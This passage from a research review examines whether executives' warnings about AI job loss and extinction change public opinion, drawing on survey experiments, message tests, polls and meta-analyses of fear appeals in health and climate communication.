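An increase of 6.7 points is substantial for three paragraphs of text. The effect ranged from 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the US to 2.7 in Germany, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effect was much harder to see when Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies. Each of the three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, which suggests that people were reacting to the subject of AI and not to the warning. The exception was taxing robots, which had clearly more support among people who read the pessimistic statement than among those who read the optimistic one. An executive who warns about job loss might therefore convince some people that the government should act, without giving them much idea of what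 it should do.

Battiston and colleagues also asked respondents to choose one of three Change.org petitions, or none. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only around 3% of the sample did. More than half of the real signatures went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read, so the petition figures in the table only show what people said they would do.

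The paper concludes that bringing AI into politics makes people less willing to mobilise. The optimistic and balanced statements did have this effect, but the pessimistic one did not significantly change people's willingness to sign in either direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that warnings make the public less willing to act, which would help people who want fewer warnings, or more willing, which would help Amodei.

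### Why some messages have more effect

Golin and Rauh's results could suggest that people change their minds only when their own job is at stake. Ladreit found some support for this, since respondents who read about the machines became more pessimistic about American jobs but not about their own. According to Battiston and colleagues, Massimo Anelli and three co-authors found in 2025 that workers who watched videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation changed their views on an automation tax and AI regulation, but not on ordinary redistribution.

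But personal risk can't be the whole explanation, since voters can evidently want the government to help other people. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention without making people think their own job was in more danger. In *Rage Against the Machine*, a British experiment with 1,041 people, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had a group of working-age adults use generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk and became more positive about the technology, yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

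How much people were surprised by what they were told explains more of the results. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the effect was larger the further the number was from the worker's own guess. Arntz and colleagues found that reassurance reduced fears of unemployment among people with neutral or pessimistic views, but not among optimists, who had probably expected as much already. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mainly among people who had started out optimistic. Menon and Zhang showed everyone in a group the same date, whatever they already believed, so most respondents may have learned little.

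This would also explain why further warnings now have less room to change opinion. The polling company Verasight found in 2026 that 78% of respondents were concerned about AI and job loss, the most widely shared view in its survey. A speaker who repeats that AI threatens jobs will mostly be talking to people who already think so. A specific, unexpected claim about an occupation whose workers think their jobs are safe would probably have more effect, if the evidence supports it.

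People's sense of fairness also matters. Ladreit's respondents did not think it was more unfair for workers to lose their jobs to machines than for other reasons. The treatment group was 4.2 percentage points more likely than the control group, at 35.7%, to say that firms were justified in replacing people with robots that did better work at a lower cost. If people see automation as a normal business decision, a warning about it gives them no particular reason to demand compensation.

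Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, found that telling people their own jobs were vulnerable to automation either lowered their support for redistributive policies or left it unchanged. But support for several of those policies rose, especially among more educated people, when respondents also read rhetoric that made the resulting inequality seem unfair. The rhetoric argued that the rich benefit from automation at the expense of workers, according to *Automation and the future of work*, a summary by the British research institute IFOW. The finding that information about risk alone did not raise support fits Zhang's results.

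An AI executive would find it hard to use Jeffrey's message, because he would be describing himself as one of the beneficiaries. A politician or a union could use it more easily. The message is also more of a political argument than a forecast, and someone who accepts all of Amodei's numbers could still reject it.

The idea that people ignore warnings with near dates because they don't believe them is the weakest of these explanations. It rests only on the result for 2060, and nobody has yet compared several dates while measuring how credible respondents found each one. If it is right, it would apply directly to Amodei's 2025 forecast, which covers almost exactly the two dates, 2026 and 2030, that had no significant effect on worry.

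### What a single text can't show

In all of these experiments, people read a message once or twice and usually answered questions within minutes. Amodei, Altman and others have repeated their warnings for years, and the public has heard them alongside news of layoffs, advertisements for AI and reassurances from Huang. Repeated warnings could gradually change what people regard as normal, or people could get used to them. An experiment with one text can't distinguish between these possibilities.

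The control groups are also a problem, because by 2024 everyone in the sample had been hearing about ChatGPT for more than a year. If earlier warnings had already convinced both groups, reading one more paragraph would make little difference, just as it would if warnings never worked. So the small effects in recent experiments can't show that two or three years of public warnings had a small effect.

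In other ways, the experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a real message. Battiston and colleagues required respondents to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. Among people who made few mistakes on these questions, the effects on policy views and petitions were roughly twice as large. Someone who glances at a headline about an executive's interview pays much less attention than these respondents did.

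The effects may also fade quickly. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, so respondents had other major news to think about. Arntz and colleagues re-interviewed 2,225 of their American respondents after four weeks, but the results were unclear, partly because the control group may have come across similar information by then.

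Most of the outcomes are also survey answers, and stated intentions can be far from behaviour. For every person who signed a petition, about 14 had said they would. The same could be true of joining a union. The experiments also mostly sampled adults, often only people in the workforce, so they can't show whether frightening forecasts will put high school students off going to college, as LeCun worries.

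Several newer experiments should fill some of these gaps. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology replacing labour, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated topic, and then see whether they opted in to upskilling. Betai and Chen (2025) registered *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that compares a text about job disruption with one about job opportunities among up to 4,000 people, mainly in low- and middle-income countries.

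The most useful study may be Okubo and Wagner's *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (2026), because it is part of a Japanese survey that has run since 2020. The researchers planned to show half of about 9,000 people a published estimate of the share of workers in jobs with high exposure to AI. They will ask everyone the same policy questions again in early 2027, about four months later, without repeating the estimate. The sample should be large enough to detect effects of about 0.06 standard deviations in the first round and 0.07 in the second. That would be enough to detect an effect as small as the one calculated above for the junior analyst, and to see whether any of it lasts.

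## Do warnings of catastrophe change minds, and do they crowd out present harms?

People who read or hear that AI could wipe out humanity usually find the idea somewhat more plausible afterward, and they don't seem to worry any less about the harms AI already causes. But when researchers compare messages by how much they would move people to act, warnings of extinction tend to rank last.

### Do extinction headlines push out other worries?

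In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They suspected that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Like Dan Hendrycks, he saw no need to choose between present risks and possible future disasters.

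The critics assumed the distraction hypothesis, that people who hear about extinction care less about harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

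Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later studies they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about existential threats should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. These are the differences, with an asterisk where a result was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests:

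| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (3,000 people, half of them British) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

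The headlines about existential threats raised the first rating by about a quarter of a point, equivalent to 6 or 7 points on a 0–100 scale. Only one of the six figures for immediate harm is negative. It comes from the second study, where the fall of 0.42 was fairly large and only just missed significance after the correction. But the same question in the third study produced a small rise, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. The third study also deserves more weight because everyone in it rated every statement, while participants in the second rated one statement for each kind of outcome.

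People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about equally. That is strange if they were picturing extinction. They may have had something milder in mind, or a ten-point scale may be too coarse to show the difference.

The editors of *Nature* could still reply that their concern was the attention of newspapers and parliaments, not of individual readers. A reader can rate both kinds of risk 8 out of 10, but front-page space and parliamentary time are limited. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings. Some of the public shares the critics' view of priorities. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31% of respondents disagreed with the extinction statement, and 36% of those, or about one in nine of all respondents, said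 that other priorities mattered more.

### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

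They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and the least compelling. If she picks a message about jobs as the most compelling and one about extinction as the least, we know from those two choices how she ranks five of the six pairs. She finds the jobs message more compelling than the other three, and the middle two more compelling than the extinction message. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown.

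She then sees another four, and continues for 15 rounds in total. She sees 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 comes up about three times for her and about 3,500 times across the whole sample. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, a message that appeared 3,500 times and was picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times (invented numbers) would score 0.2. A score of zero means people picked it as most and least compelling equally often.

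Jobs was the highest-scoring topic, followed by children, and the three messages about children did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

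MaxDiff's main advantage over ordinary ratings is that people can't call everything important, but its scores are only relative. One of the six themes has to come last, even if all of them would get people to sign a petition. Someone who would sign a petition about extinction, but is a little more willing to sign one about jobs, lowers the extinction message's score.

The test also didn't measure whether any message changed people's beliefs. Nobody had to act on their choice either, and people sign far fewer petitions than they say they will. Jobs were the winning theme, but while people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

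Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or study how to influence AI policy. One of these, the Centre for Future Generations, describes the work as a way to mobilise the public in its summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*. The researchers want governments to reduce existential risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about it would fail. But they also recommend building support around everyday harms first and then widening the resulting laws to cover catastrophe, and the result suits that plan. They concede that such a campaign could stall at small measures such as parental controls for chatbots.

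A randomised trial in Britain reached a similar result with a stronger design. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trial by Social Change Lab, which researches social movements. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and the trial then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index probably sets the most effective harm at 100, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean 14% of people.

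More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. The trial may also have been too small to rank the middle of the list reliably. Social Change Lab planned to compare eight conditions, according to its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the trial kept to that plan, each condition had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.19 standard deviations between two conditions.

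### Minds changed by a talk, an article or a video

Some people change their estimates a lot after hearing the full argument. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The speaker was Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

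About 180 people came, and 89 of them could be matched across the surveys before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer after the event and six gave a lower one.

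Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. People who had heard a great deal moved by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the finding about job forecasts that people react most to what surprises them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when some people may have felt they had known less than they thought.

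People who choose to attend an evening lecture with that title are not typical. Before the talk, this audience's median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to nearly the same question, although the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Already, 93% of the audience agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. We therefore can't tell from the survey how people who would never attend such a talk would react to it. The results may be skewed further because 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been the least impressed.

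The event also had no control group. If people at an unrelated lecture had raised their average estimate by 2 points because answering the question once had set them thinking, the talk's own effect would be about 4 points instead of 6. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may also give the answer he seems to want, even when answering anonymously.

An earlier study in the US and the Netherlands had the same weakness. A group that campaigns on existential risk recruited 500 people in ten sets of 50 and gave each set an article or a video about the danger from AI. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The campaigners also reported that 40% of participants became more aware of the risk, meaning they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned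 it for the first time. That number means little without the share who ranked it lower. If the material had no effect and a third of people moved up and a third down at random, the same method would still have counted a third of participants as more aware.

Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments are the best evidence that warnings raise concern about catastrophe. The two studies without control groups also found that concern rose, but their numbers shouldn't be read as the effect of a warning on the general public.

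### Do people turn away from thoughts of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to people's avoidance of thoughts about death. According to psychology's terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They then play down or reject whatever reminded them. On this account, a line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention, but most would then dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

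The evidence from other experiments mostly goes against it. If readers dismissed extinction messages, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines should have left ratings of existential risk where they were, or lowered them, but the ratings went up. In another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, messages about AI catastrophe in a fearful tone raised perceived risk the most, and they also made people more inclined to look for information and discuss the subject. A hopeful message won more support for regulation, partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. (The next section takes up the theory behind that result.)

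Even their own message test is hard to square with the idea that the AI message fails because it is about death. Two other themes, weapons of mass destruction and children, also involve death, and both beat existential risk. In the focus groups on children, participants kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That seems right, but then the AI message is held back because people have nothing to compare it with, not because it is about dying.

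Focus groups in the summer of 2026 had similar results. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants used dials to record their reactions to a script about AI risk. In the first round, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

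Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other things too, such as admitting openly that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the results can't be attributed to the incident alone. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An executive who wants mandatory testing, for example, may not need to convince people of the extinction risk first.

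The experiments can't rule out a simpler kind of avoidance, in which people don't read the warnings at all. Paid participants have to read what researchers give them, and the Harvard audience chose to come, but anyone else can scroll past a headline about catastrophe.

### What polls have found since September 2026

Most Americans expressed concern about AI in polls taken after the September warnings. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48% to 31%. A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people,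 and wanted development slowed but not stopped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

These polls can't show that opinion moved, let alone that the executives moved it. In November 2025, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. In early June 2026, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) put the share of voters who thought extinction likely at 27%. The pollsters asked different questions of somewhat different groups, so belief in extinction probably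 didn't halve in seven months and then more than double by September. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the answers hardly changed, but the question was whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, not whether it would cause a catastrophe.

Claims that concern has fallen are just as shaky. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, cite its survey as evidence that such concern was holding steady at around 60%.

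The September polls suggest that talk of rogue AI hasn't pushed out other fears. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The first answer covers future biological attacks as well as present harms, so the result only loosely supports Hoes and Gilardi.

People can tell a pollster they are worried about AI without having it on their minds. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, without offering a list. An estimated 9% named AI and 58% named climate change. In the poll by The Argument, only 6% of US voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included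 AI. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, hardly more than the 6% of voters overall.

That could be because voters avoid thinking about death, don't see what they could do about the danger, or chose "likely" as an easy answer to a question they had never thought about. The poll came before the September warnings, so it can't show whether those moved AI up voters' lists of priorities.

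## Does frightening people help or backfire?

On average, frightening messages persuade people somewhat more than mild ones, and they work better when they also describe a way to reduce the danger. But almost all of the evidence comes from health campaigns, which usually recommend a vaccine, a condom or a medical check. An AI executive who warns about mass unemployment or extinction has no action that simple to recommend.

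### How fear is supposed to work

In the 1950s psychologists thought that fear appeals worked best when they caused moderate fear, because too little wouldn't move people and too much would make them stop listening. Experiments gave this idea little support, and researchers had largely dropped it by the end of the 1970s. In 1970 Howard Leventhal suggested instead that a frightening message sets off two processes, one in which people try to deal with the danger and another in which they try to calm themselves down. But he couldn't specify when each would happen. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an answer in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Her theory, the extended parallel process model, tries to explain why fear appeals fail as well as why they succeed.

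Allen and Witte (2004) explain the model in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*. Suppose a man reads a leaflet about skin cancer. He first judges the threat by how bad the disease is (its severity) and how likely he is to get it (his susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, he ignores the rest of the leaflet. If it seems serious and likely to affect him, he becomes afraid, and the fear makes him consider the leaflet's advice.

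He then judges efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is his belief that the advice works, for example that sunscreen prevents skin cancer. Self-efficacy is his belief that he can follow it. If he believes both, he thinks about the danger and will probably take the advice. If he doubts either, he is still afraid, so he deals with the fear instead. He may deny that he is at risk, refuse to think about the subject, or decide that somebody is trying to manipulate him, which psychologists call reactance.

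The model adds severity and susceptibility to get threat, adds the two parts of efficacy, and then multiplies threat by efficacy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that threat and efficacy each run from 0 to 10. Raising threat from 4 to 8 increases the product by 32 if efficacy is 8, but by only 4 if efficacy is 1. More frightening facts therefore add little to the product for people who think they can't do anything, and Witte expects the extra fear to make them more defensive.

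When a message doesn't mention whether people can do anything effective about a threat, they rely on their experience and existing beliefs. A smoker already knows that quitting would help, even if a poster doesn't mention it. Few people who read about rogue AI have any relevant experience.

### What reviews of the experiments found

Several meta-analyses have pooled the results of these experiments. An influential one, Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), drew on more than 100 articles. Strong fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than weak ones did, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.15, or about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. They increased defensive responses even more, with a correlation of 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. A message can therefore make part of its audience defensive and still persuade people on average.

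Defensive responses were most common when a strong fear appeal came with little reason to believe in the advice, as Witte's model predicts. Witte and Allen also found that threat and efficacy each made messages more persuasive. Contrary to the model, a high level of one didn't significantly increase the effect of the other, but they cautioned against drawing conclusions from this.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2012) blamed the field's inconsistent results on poor methods. They counted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat had a statistically significant effect only when efficacy was high, where it changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations. When efficacy was low, the effect was negative and narrowly missed significance. They concluded that campaigners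 should use threats only after a pilot study has shown that their campaign raises efficacy.

This was a stricter test of the theory than Witte and Allen's, but it included only six studies. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues analyzed a much broader set of 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, people who saw the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, or about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

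The two reviews partly disagree because they mean different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that mentioned efficacy with messages that left it out. Leaving it out need not make people feel helpless, since readers of a frightening leaflet about gum disease already know that they can brush their teeth. Other experiments deliberately lower efficacy. In one that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, people read a frightening message about bulimia that urged them to seek help. Compared with a milder message, it increased help-seeking by 1.4 standard deviations when it assured readers that getting help would be easy, but reduced it by 0.6 when it warned that this would be hard. Each comparison involved only 22 people, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the pattern is the one Witte predicted.

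*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), the most recent large synthesis, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Messages that cast doubt on whether the advice would work still had a positive effect of 0.23. Messages that told people they would find the advice hard to follow had an effect of 0.09, which could easily be zero. Neither kind backfired on average, but these two estimates rest on only 17 and 10 comparisons, respectively.

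Bigsby and Albarracín also found that telling people the advice works (response efficacy) mattered more than telling them they can follow it (self-efficacy). Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they claimed that the advice works and 0.18 when they made no such claim. Claims about self-efficacy made almost no difference. This goes against Witte's model, in which people need to believe both, but only one of the 84 papers had varied self-efficacy by itself.

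The main results compare as follows, in standard deviations:

| Review | Evidence | Fear appeals overall | With efficacy | Without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | 0.2 to 0.3 | | |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.31 | Negative (not significant) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

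The last two rows are not independent. Dolores Albarracín worked on both reviews, and the 2022 one added only 15 comparisons that the earlier one lacked. In both reviews, frightening messages worked better when they also described an effective response. Albarracín advised against relying on fear alone. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she thought teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

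Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, so a speaker probably gains little by making a grim forecast more frightening. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, as for things they have to keep doing, such as exercising. Mentioning death didn't have the effects that terror management theory predicts, which is one more reason to doubt that extinction messages are weak simply because they are about dying.

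It's less clear how far these findings apply to other people and subjects. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples, and the average participant was about 23. Four fifths of Bigsby and Albarracín's messages concerned health, and most of the recommended actions were things like using condoms, giving up smoking or checking for cancer. Even in health, few studies measure real behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

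### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than gum disease does, because nobody can stop it alone. Witte applied her model to environmental dangers in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), but frightening messages have had much weaker effects on that topic. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for environmental messages, the smallest of any topic, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society. They counted attitudes, and Bigsby and Albarracín didn't, so frightening messages may change what people think about the environment more than what they do about it. Both the 0.06 and the 0.24 come from only about a dozen comparisons.

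Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole's 2009 article *Fear Won't Do It* examined how people in Britain reacted to images of climate change. Dramatic and shocking images got people's attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to make people feel distant from it or unable to do anything. People engaged more with images that connected climate change to their everyday lives. This fits Witte's model well. However, the research relied mainly on people's descriptions of their feelings, so it can't show what they would have done after seeing different images.

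Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested one way gloom could backfire. Many people believe that the world is basically fair, and a story in which innocent children suffer for other people's emissions contradicts that belief. For their 2011 paper *Apocalypse Soon?*, they had 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read an article about global warming that ended either in catastrophe or with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the catastrophic version. In a second experiment, with 45 people, they used a word puzzle to prompt half of them to think of the world as just. After watching a frightening video, those people were more sceptical than the other half and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

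Their explanation is plausible, and it could apply to AI, since a warning that a few companies might kill everybody describes an unfair world. But the samples were tiny. By the rule used earlier for the job-loss experiments, a comparison between two halves of a group of 97 can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.57 standard deviations. For a group of 45, the threshold is about 0.84. Messages typically have much smaller effects, so experiments this small tend to exaggerate any effect they find.

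Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many collaborators (2024) ran the largest test, randomly assigning 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or a control group. One intervention was a gloomy message designed to provoke negative emotions about climate change. Afterwards participants reported their beliefs, their support for climate policies, and whether they would share information about climate change on social media. They could also do the tedious task of searching through pages of numbers, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page they finished.

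The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. No intervention made people do more of the tedious task, and several made them do less, perhaps partly because the intervention itself had already taken time and effort. Other approaches, such as writing a letter to someone in a future generation, worked best for beliefs and policy support, but even those changed the answers by less than 3%. Most of the benefits were limited to people who weren't already sceptical about climate change.

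An AI executive should expect something similar. A frightening forecast may spread widely, as Amodei's have, but the number of people who share it is a poor guide to how many will spend an evening acting on it. Sharing also takes the forecast to people who will see only the headline, without whatever advice came with it.

### Fear during the pandemic

On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain's first Covid lockdown, a group of behavioural scientists who advised the government wrote a paper on how to get more people to follow social distancing rules. They thought a substantial number of people still didn't feel personally threatened, and suggested raising the sense of threat among the complacent with "hard-hitting emotional messaging". Critics have often quoted this line as proof that the government set out to scare the public, but they less often quote the next one, which says that such messages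 must also make clear what people can do to reduce the threat.

That follows Witte's model, and the conditions for it were good. Staying at home was easy to understand and possible for many people, and it obviously made catching the virus less likely. But we can't tell whether fear made people comply, because the government introduced a legal lockdown, daily briefings and financial support at about the same time.

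Charles Dorison, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2022) showed 15,929 people in 84 countries the same advice about avoiding COVID-19. Some read that they could protect themselves and others by following it (a gain frame). Others read that they could endanger themselves and others by not following it (a loss frame). The loss frame made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their intentions, their views on policy or how much information they looked for. The result held across countries, three versions of the wording and 560 ways of analysing the data.

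Loss frames and fear appeals are different, though researchers sometimes treat them as the same thing, as *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* does. Both groups in Dorison's experiment were given the same facts and the same recommended response, with only the emphasis changed, so the experiment doesn't show that telling people about a deadly virus was pointless. By 2020 most people also knew that the virus was dangerous, so another reminder could add little.

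Older studies point the same way. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies in which gain frames were more persuasive than loss frames for preventing disease. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) found almost no difference in anger or reactance between the two frames. An executive who wants mandatory testing could therefore say that tests would catch dangerous models before release, rather than that dangerous models will escape without them. This would give the same information and probably cause less anxiety.

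### What an office worker or a voter can do

Suppose an accounts clerk hears that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. She knows that losing her job would be serious, and if she is like the average US worker, she already sees about a 20% chance that AI will take it within two years. In Witte's model, she next considers what she can do.

She could retrain, but nobody can tell her with much confidence which occupations will be safe. Even if she knows she could pass the course, she has good reason to doubt that retraining would work. It also takes months or years of effort, and fear appeals work less well for sustained behaviour than for a single act. If she can't think of anything better, the model predicts that she will try to reduce her fear instead. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* summarises this as distancing oneself emotionally from the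 risk or denying it.

Golin and Rauh's experiment partly fits this prediction. Bad news made their respondents want more from governments and unions but didn't make them plan to retrain, perhaps because they thought collective protection would help more than another qualification. The drop in intentions to vote looks more like a defensive response. But Golin and Rauh didn't measure efficacy, so this is only one way to read their results.

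The model also provides a possible reason, besides disbelief, why the nearer dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment didn't significantly raise worry. A nearer date leaves people less time to prepare, and some may have reacted by playing down the danger. To test this, researchers would have to ask people whether they thought they could prepare in time.

A voter who hears that AI could cause human extinction is in a harder position, because only collective responses are available. A condom works regardless of what anybody else does, but a petition for a law on AI works only if enough other people support it, politicians pass the law, and the law prevents the disaster, which probably requires other countries to cooperate. If the voter gives these steps chances of 50%, 40% and 50% (again invented), the chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, and signing the petition hardly changes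 that chance.

This could explain why messages about extinction did so badly in tests of which messages would move people to act. Those tests didn't measure efficacy either, but the American experiment mentioned in the previous section gives the idea some support. In that experiment, a hopeful message won more support for regulation, partly by making regulation seem more likely to work.

However, people often take part in collective action even though their own contribution is tiny. Millions vote in elections they know their vote won't decide. They may vote because they think it's their duty, because their friends do, or because they enjoy being part of something. Witte built his model to explain how people protect themselves, and it mostly leaves out these motives. So a low chance of making a difference may discourage a voter much less than it would a smoker who has been told that quitting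 won't help.

### What a speaker could truthfully recommend

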